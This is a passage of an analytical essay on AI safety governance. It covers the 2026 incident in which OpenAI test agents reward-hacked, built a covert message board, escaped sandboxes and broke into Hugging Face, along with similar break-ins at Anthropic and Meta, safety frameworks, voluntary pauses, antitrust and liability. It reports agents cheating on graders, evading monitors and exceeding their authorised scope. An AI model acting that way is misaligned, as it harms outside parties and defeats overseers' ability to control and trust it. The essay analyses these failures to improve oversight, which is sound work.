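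If three safeguards each miss one dangerous situation in ten and fail independently, one situation in 1,000 gets past all three. If a company removes two of them, one in ten gets through, even if the company had a sensible reason for each removal. Someone therefore has to track which safeguards remain. At Uber the head of operations had that duty alongside his main job, and in Arizona no official had it. Uber later created a safety department independent of its developers, and the NTSB recommended that Arizona have experts review each company's plans before granting a permit.

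The crash suggests that engineering needs institutional support, though the company can provide some of it. It is much weaker evidence that competition caused the carelessness, because a company might want more test cars on the road simply to collect more data, not because a rival is close.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and each was supposed to work alone. They improvised a message board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.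 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they inferred from a published paper that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

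OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that such behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Rewarding a model for cheating is an old problem, and OpenAI says in its technical report that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Some still get through, partly because developers sometimes want the model to find a clever shortcut.

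The test itself made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's builders had not meant to include impossible tasks, but they had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI could have dropped the 198, though a test of a model's greatest abilities needs some tasks that earlier models failed. A less drastic precaution would have been to let an agent report that a task looked impossible and stop without penalty.

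OpenAI also left out safeguards it already had. It monitored the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It has revised that system since July, so the July version might have done worse. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than a hundredfold.

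The table sorts the main causes and gives the repair that OpenAI announced for each.

| Cause | Was there a known method? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes rewarded cheating | Only a partial one | Score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did |
| The sandbox depended on software with flaws that nobody knew about | None for the flaws themselves, but extra layers of isolation would have helped | Separate layers of isolation, with regular automated attacks to test them |
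| Agents had impossible tasks and no reason to stop | Yes, at least in part | Reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely |
| Monitors did not cover these tests | Yes | Monitor all training and evaluation in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Staff saw warnings and did not pass them on | Yes, but it was unclear who had to act | Rules on who must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it |

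The first two rows describe gaps in knowledge that matter more as models improve. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). If they are right, a law requiring every developer to use today's best methods would still leave some of this risk.

### The warnings before the attack

The case in the last row of the table is the closest parallel to Uber. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a security tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced it to the same test and to the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

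On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew of, but OpenAI says that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new message board by the next day. OpenAI discovered the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

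Staff were on call for security alarms, and researchers had noticed odd behaviour a month earlier, but apparently nobody was responsible for connecting the two. Better detection would not have fixed this, because the detectors had already worked. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also paused some training. The legal consequences are still unfolding.

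### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

The tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations were misconfigured and lacked the usual monitoring, according to Anadolu Agency's report of the company's disclosure in July 2026. If so, these incidents also involved a known method that nobody applied properly, since a developer can check that a test is sealed off before starting it. Whether the fault lay with a careless employee or a missing procedure depends on whether anybody had the job of checking.

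Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. This makes it harder to blame the problem on one company's habits, but the admission alone does not show which precaution was missing.

### Who investigates, and what they may ask

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable causes of transport accidents and evaluate how well government agencies protect the public. It could therefore criticise Arizona and the federal road safety agency as well as Uber. No body with similar powers investigated the Hugging Face attack for the reports published in August 2026. OpenAI investigated itself with the help of advisers and invited Wijk and colleagues to study the agents' behaviour.

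The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used its models for free in their analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. It set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their findings.

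Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work, so they did not independently confirm in their report that monitoring would have caught the agents a day early, or that the product's usual instructions would have made attacks a hundred times rarer. A company has some reason to favour such findings, because an accident is less alarming if the company's existing tools could have stopped it.

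METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models involved and study their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

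More access to models would not reveal whether commercial pressure played a part. OpenAI mentions no such pressure in its summary of the incident. It says the safeguards were weaker because it needed to measure what its models could do, but does not say whether a deadline or a rival influenced its decision to carry on testing. The seven questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed on with OpenAI covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and the test itself, but not why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

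## Whether developers can hold back without being forced

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July despite several warnings. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped much of its most advanced training, though no law required it to. A company that gives up weeks of training while its competitors continue looks like a counterexample to the fourth premise, that rivals skip precautions, unless it holds back only after an accident.

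### Safety frameworks and their clauses about rivals

A developer usually sets out its voluntary precautions in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond. It picks some dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and describes in advance what would count as each level of risk. It then tests each new model, decides which level it has reached, and applies the safeguards for that level. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer should wait.

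OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and its top level is Critical. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. It already required monitoring whenever a model this capable used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

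The developer writes the policy, runs the tests and judges the results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The developer can also rewrite the policy, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done with rivals in mind.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked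 a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's provision may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the whole framework.

One company's restraint does little to prevent misuse if a competitor releases the dangerous system anyway, because a hacker whom one company turns away can go to another. This is a fair defence of such clauses for misuse, but a poor one for most accidents. If a rival's agent deletes its customers' files, OpenAI can still protect its own customers by preventing its agent from doing the same. A rival's carelessness makes a company's own precautions pointless only if the first careless system creates all of the danger.

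Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. A company with a long lead can pause without falling behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model the leader also takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But the danger in that model is greatest when the teams are level, and then no team has the lead it would need to pause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

| What stopped | What came before it | How long | Known cost |
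|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Delays to research |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Restarted on 28 August | Delay to that run |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Break-ins at three organisations by Claude models during tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Unclear |
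| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model that used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | 11 days of its most advanced training |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI still listed it as held back on 18 November | A missed release |

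OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no dollar figure. The company probably lost less than the length of the first pause suggests. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work.

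Some of the burden continues after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Leike thought that even a 10% overhead might be prohibitive for a model that customers rent, but OpenAI's estimate covers training and evaluation, which customers aren't billed for directly.

The September pause did make OpenAI safer. The company set teams of its own agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement saying that the agents found unknown flaws in the software it used, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. They did not find an easy way out that also hid their activity from the monitors. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training.

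OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had stopped training in solidarity and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI had resumed.

### Whether it takes an accident

OpenAI's record suggests that it acted after an accident but not after earlier warnings. Its staff noticed trouble three times between late May and early July but did not end the tests. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It faced much the same competitors in June as in August, so rivalry did not make a pause impossible. The main difference by August was that OpenAI knew more about the danger and more people outside the company knew about it.

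A purely selfish company might do the same. In the invented example, the tests cut the risk of a $1 billion loss by three-quarters and cost the developer $40 million if its rival skips them. They are not worth running when the untested risk is 2%, but they are once the developer puts that risk above about 5.3%, because three-quarters of 5.3% of $1 billion is about $40 million. An accident can easily raise the developer's estimate that far, but a few months without one can lower it again and give the developer a reason to stop testing.

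The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI held the model back because of what internal tests found, which is how a safety framework should work. But the news came about a week after the September escape, when the company was already under scrutiny. OpenAI was also selling GPT-6 Astra by then, so customers still had a new model. And customers notice when an agent exceeds its authority, so a company has a commercial reason to fix that fault first.

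None of these cases tests how long a company would hold back while rivals gained on it. The longest pause with a known end lasted only weeks, and Anthropic was slowing some of its own work at about the same time. The rest of the industry kept launching products. NDTV cites Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September, and adds its own count of at least 10 to 12 models and variants from the big American developers. Those figures are a poor measure of the pace of training, since developers had trained most of these models earlier.

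*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates what longer restraint by one company would achieve. In Gan's baseline, if one of the three racing companies cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6%. Acting alone achieves 27% of the benefit of a common rule, and the company gives up most of its chance of the prize. A slight slowdown by one of the three can backfire, because its rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company would keep without it.

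### Conditions for holding back together

In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to take precautions on the understanding that others will too.

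- Companies trust one another (high trust).
- All of them gain a lot if they all cooperate (shared upside).
- A company that cooperates alone loses little (low exposure).
- A company that cheats on the others gains little (low advantage).
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

The two-firm version of the invented example shows why trust is not enough. There, skipping the tests beats testing by $25 million whatever the rival does, so a firm that is completely certain its rival will test still skips. Something has to reduce the advantage first. Suppose each firm puts down a deposit and forfeits $30 million if it skips while the other tests. Cheating now earns nothing, while testing earns $5 million if the rival tests and loses $25 million if it doesn't. If *q* is the chance that the rival tests, testing pays when

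5*q* − 25(1 − *q*) > 0

which means that *q* must be above 83%. Trust now matters, but the firms need a great deal of it. If the loss from testing alone fell from $25 million to $5 million, 50% would be enough.

This makes the competitor clauses look more reasonable. A company risks less by adopting a precaution if it can drop it once its rivals have dropped theirs. Such a clause could help cooperation start, although it also means that one defector can lead every company to lower its standards.

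To improve these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, though they don't believe it, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can be self-fulfilling.

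Trust may be hardest to build across borders. According to an opinion piece in Observer, China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies. They would check safety practices, report incidents and follow the development of new models. According to Observer, Anthropic has begun to do this and has let outsiders evaluate its latest model before release. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

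Evaluators inside a company could give its rivals reason to believe that it is keeping its word, and they could see a secret restart of training weeks before any announcement. They can also find faults that staff have missed. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the repairs.

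The evaluators' independence is limited because the company decides whom to admit and what they may see. An evaluator who finds a danger can report it, but the company still decides whether to stop.

Observer prefers checks on release to any slowdown in research. It compares AI to the drug industry, where laboratories experiment freely but new compounds must pass tests before they are sold. A compound rarely leaves the laboratory by itself, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during testing, so checks on release would not have stopped them.

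### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises its four layers of oversight in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026): internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems or gaining unintended access.

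The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies have since accepted some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. Companies have previously fallen short of promises made at the White House, including Google's 2023 pledge to publish safety reports.

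Gan's objection would apply even if every company did all of this on time. The accord leaves each company free to choose how much computing power it puts into capability research, so each still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise about speed would also fail, because a company whose rivals had all slowed down would gain by speeding up again.

The reply is that the accord can make accidents rarer without slowing anybody. In Gan's own model, if companies doubled the share of their computing power devoted to safety, from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%, even though they would respond by racing faster. The model also leaves out much of what an auditor does. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor with a list of the company's tests and a list of what it monitored could have spotted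 the gap in an afternoon. Closing it would have taken some computing power but would not have required an agreement about speed.

So Gan is probably right about the race, but the accord could still prevent accidents that happen because nobody switched on a known safeguard. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does, because the companies do not have to publish the audit results.

### The obstacle in competition law

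Antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors that restrict competition, even if each company could lawfully make the same choice alone. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They say the agreement would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

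Their main evidence is that Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed it the same day. The complaint also cites the employees' statement from July. This may not amount to an agreement, since executives can share an opinion without promising one another anything.

The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer says it "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private deals. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down alone and object only to the "shortcut" of collective restraint. But if the fourth premise is right, competition hurts a company most when it holds back alone.

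Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and work on standards are judged by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Askell and colleagues also distinguish safety agreements from cartels. An agreement about speed is harder to defend, because faster improvement is a large part of what subscribers pay for. The legal risk is therefore probably greatest for the agreements that would do most to slow a race. Even the accord carries some legal risk, since its signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards", which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns.

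Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already proposed legislation and guidance from regulators. A waiver would settle which conversations are legal, but companies that agreed to slow down would still need a way to detect cheating.

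The administration has shown little enthusiasm for slowing the AI race. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said at an antitrust event that it was "a blessing" to see one laboratory's model overtake another's every week. He also said that antitrust agencies should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Agency restraint would give the companies only limited protection, because private plaintiffs can sue on their own.

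## Liability and insurance: making developers pay for accidents

Liability does not require companies to agree on anything, so it avoids the antitrust problem. A developer that has to pay for the harm its system does to other people has a reason to take precautions even when its rivals don't. That makes liability a good test of the argument's sixth premise, that institutions can remove or at least weaken the pressure to skip precautions.

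### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates strict liability with a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. The law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people are careful. Weil wants similar treatment for developing the most advanced AI. Porcaro (2026) argued for it in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, after the attack on Hugging Face.

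In the simplest economic models, both rules lead to the right amount of care. Let *x* be what a developer spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *H* the harm to everyone. The total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, which is lowest when

−*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1

The combined cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest when the last dollar spent on precautions prevents one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable developer pays both costs, so it chooses this level of precaution out of self-interest. Under negligence, the court sets the same level as its standard of reasonable care, and the developer meets it to avoid paying damages.

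Suppose testing costs $200 an hour, and the fault that turns up once in 400 hours of testing will do $4.5 million of harm if the developer misses it. A developer that must pay for all of this harm stops testing after about 1,610 hours, when another hour would prevent less than $200 of expected harm and the chance of having missed the fault is 1.8%. A developer that must pay for only $1 million of the harm stops after about 1,010 hours, with an 8% chance of having missed the fault.

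Negligence and strict liability differ more in practice than in theory. To find a developer negligent, a court has to identify a precaution it should have taken, which is hard when even experts don't know what would have worked. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that courts don't know about, and to consider whether to release the model at all.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies to take over their customers' lines of business. The open-source worry is understandable, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to change cannot supervise what people do with it.

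### The invented example with full liability

In the invented example, an accident costs the developer $1 billion and other people $3.5 billion. Testing cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. If the law makes the developer pay the full $4.5 billion, testing saves it an expected $67.5 million (1.5% of $4.5 billion), up from $15 million when it bears only its own losses. The table compares each firm's result with what it would get if neither tested.

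| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | Firm +$57.5 million, rival +$57.5 million | Firm +$27.5 million, rival +$30 million |
| **Firm skips** | Firm +$30 million, rival +$27.5 million | Both $0 |

Each firm is $27.5 million better off if it tests, whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust or check on the other. The law doesn't have to be perfect, because testing alone is worthwhile once the developer would lose more than about $2.67 billion in an accident ($40 million divided by 1.5%). It would lose $1 billion even without liability, so courts need to make it pay for only about 48% of the harm to others.

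Full liability doesn't remove the reward for speed. If the delay cost $60 million in sales instead of $30 million, testing would cost a fully liable firm $70 million and save it $67.5 million, so it would skip the tests. But the rival would gain the sales that the firm lost, so the tests would still cost the two firms together only $10 million. The standard result assumes that a precaution costs society what it costs the developer, which isn't true in a race. In Gan's model, making each company count all the danger it adds to the others closes only 61% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination.

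### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose the firm in the example is worth $2 billion. It cannot lose more than that in an accident, so testing saves it at most 1.5% of $2 billion, or $30 million. Testing costs the firm $40 million if its rival skips the tests, so the firm skips them too. The same liability law then no longer changes what the firm does.

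Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. But he also says that a company close to its limit may spend more on precautions because the money would otherwise go to victims. In the example, that extra incentive is worth about $200,000, far too little to matter, and Trout agrees that it is weak for rare catastrophes.

The usual solution is to make insurance compulsory. An insurer that breaks even would charge the firm $70 million to cover harm to others if it skips the tests and $17.5 million if it runs them. Testing would therefore save the firm $52.5 million in premiums and $15 million of its own losses, so even a firm worth $2,000 million would test. It would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it could skip the tests and the insurance, and paying $70 million for cover would save it only $20 million in expected damages. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's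 research on drilling companies as evidence that an insurance mandate can improve outcomes. A government can instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, which some theorists prefer when a company has more control over the likelihood of an accident than over its severity.

The largest AI developers are worth far more than the $4.5 billion in the example, so only a much larger catastrophe would make them judgment-proof. But a company's valuation is not cash, and it could collapse after an accident, when victims seek compensation. Smaller developers have less to lose. Kahn's newsletter lists a bankruptcy filing by Character.AI, a chatbot company that parents had sued, though he doesn't link the filing to the lawsuits there.

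### Proof and delay

Victims also have to show that the system caused the harm, even under strict liability. If they can prove this in only one case in four, the expected saving from testing in the example falls from $67.5 million to about $28 million, and the firm skips the tests. Courts could make up for this by quadrupling damages, but then an accident could cost the firm $15 billion, and more companies would be unable to pay.

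Proving that a chatbot caused harm is especially hard because the harm depends on a person's decisions, and a court cannot observe what that person would have done without the chatbot. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company denied that ChatGPT caused his death, blamed his "misuse" of it, and said Raine had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at 11.

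Liability should be easier to prove when an agent attacks a company during a test. Legal experts quoted in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* said there is little doubt about who controlled the agent in such cases, unless the model is open-source. But negligence also depends on whether the developer could foresee the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor, said foreseeability could be hard to show when a model misbehaves in a new way, and that the result may be "victims without perpetrators". After the incidents of 2026, developers will find it harder to claim they could not foresee an agent escaping from a test.

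Lawsuits also take years. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, damages it pays eight years after the accident count for less than half their face value. In the example, testing would then save the company $39.5 million, slightly less than the $40 million it costs. A company that expects to win a race in two years may discount a distant judgment much more heavily. Insurance is the main remedy for this too, because a company pays the premium before any accident happens.

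Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most injury suits end in dismissal or settlement, so few lead to a trial or a precedent. A settlement still costs the developer money, but it gives other developers little idea of what the law requires of them. Ball also warns that insurance depends on predictable courts. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford cover, and some could not get it at all.

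### Harm too large for any court

If an accident destroyed a country's economy or killed everybody, nobody could pay for the damage, and perhaps nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such scenarios. He therefore proposes that courts charge developers for these risks in advance through punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. When a smaller accident shows that a developer had also taken an uninsurable risk, the court would add damages for that risk.

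Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. Since the smaller accident has only a 1% chance of happening, a court would have to make the developer pay $10 billion in punitive damages for it, 100 times the compensation, to make the developer bear the catastrophe's expected harm.

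A developer could respond by preventing only the smaller accident. It might add a monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour but would miss a more capable model hiding its actions. The developer would then escape the punitive damages and leave the catastrophe just as likely. Weil acknowledges this danger, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Courts would need a good understanding of AI to apply that test.

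In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout makes several objections to Weil's plan. No court has used punitive damages this way, and it might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. It might be hard to find smaller accidents that reliably correlate with the larger risk. Developers would also get only an indirect and unreliable signal of what they should have prevented. Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. In the example above, the fee for the catastrophe would be $100 million per release, whether or not anything went wrong.

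Both plans require someone to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the right fee would be $10 million, and no test could reliably tell the two probabilities apart. Trout's fee at least lets experts debate the estimate before an accident, whereas a jury would have to choose one afterwards, with a victim in front of them.

Weil sees liability as the main instrument for governing AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil wants the law reformed first. He writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages. He now proposes combining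 punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

### When insurance reduces accidents

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In the example, a firm that can pay for all the harm it might cause will test if it has no insurance. If it buys a policy that costs the same whether it tests or not, testing saves it only the $15 million of its own losses, so it stops testing. To make testing worthwhile again, the insurer has to cut the premium by at least $25 million for a firm that tests.

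In Trout's account, insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can inspect a company, set its premium according to its precautions, leave it to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. They can also pay for safety research that no single company would fund. American car insurers, for example, set up an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout thinks these efforts have the most room to outweigh moral hazard in catastrophic third-party accidents, where market pressure is weakest.

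Insurers have a mixed record in cybersecurity. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Talesh's research on how cyber insurers act as unofficial regulators by turning disputed risks into standards that customers must meet. Trout cites other work showing that insurers have sometimes helped customers "lawyer" their way out of liability. More generally, he says, critics have documented insurers that encouraged box-ticking or charged too little for risk to win business. In the last case, competition between insurers recreates the problem insurance was supposed to solve.

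Nuclear power provides a more encouraging precedent, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on it for AI. Under America's Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a common pool, up to a limit for each reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the Act caps the total the industry pays, so operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. A federal regulator supervises the same plants, which makes it hard to say how much of their safety record is due to insurance.

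For AI, Trout recommends that a single specialised insurer cover a few major developers against catastrophes, since it would have no rival to undercut. Ideally, the developers would own it jointly. He would not let a developer meet the mandate through an insurer it alone owns, because the developer would still bear its own risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

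Trout works for a company that insures AI, and would presumably benefit if more developers had to buy cover. He says the company did not fund his research, and he expects a broad and permissive mandate to work badly, so his argument is more than a sales pitch. The main weakness is pricing. Insurers can learn from thousands of car crashes a day, but they have very few serious AI accidents to study, and a fault in one popular model could produce claims from many customers at once.

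### The law in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. To help victims prove their case, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, for instance if the company refuses to disclose it. The directive also removes earlier limits on liability and covers medically recognised psychological harm, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

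But the directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents that attacked it were in a test, not on the market. If most of the $3.5 billion in the invented example were other businesses' losses, the directive would give the developer little reason to test. Member states also have to put the directive into national law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

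The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but it withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so claims outside the product rules still depend on national law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new rules to cover testing and development, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. According to Stanciuc, Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

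### The American cases

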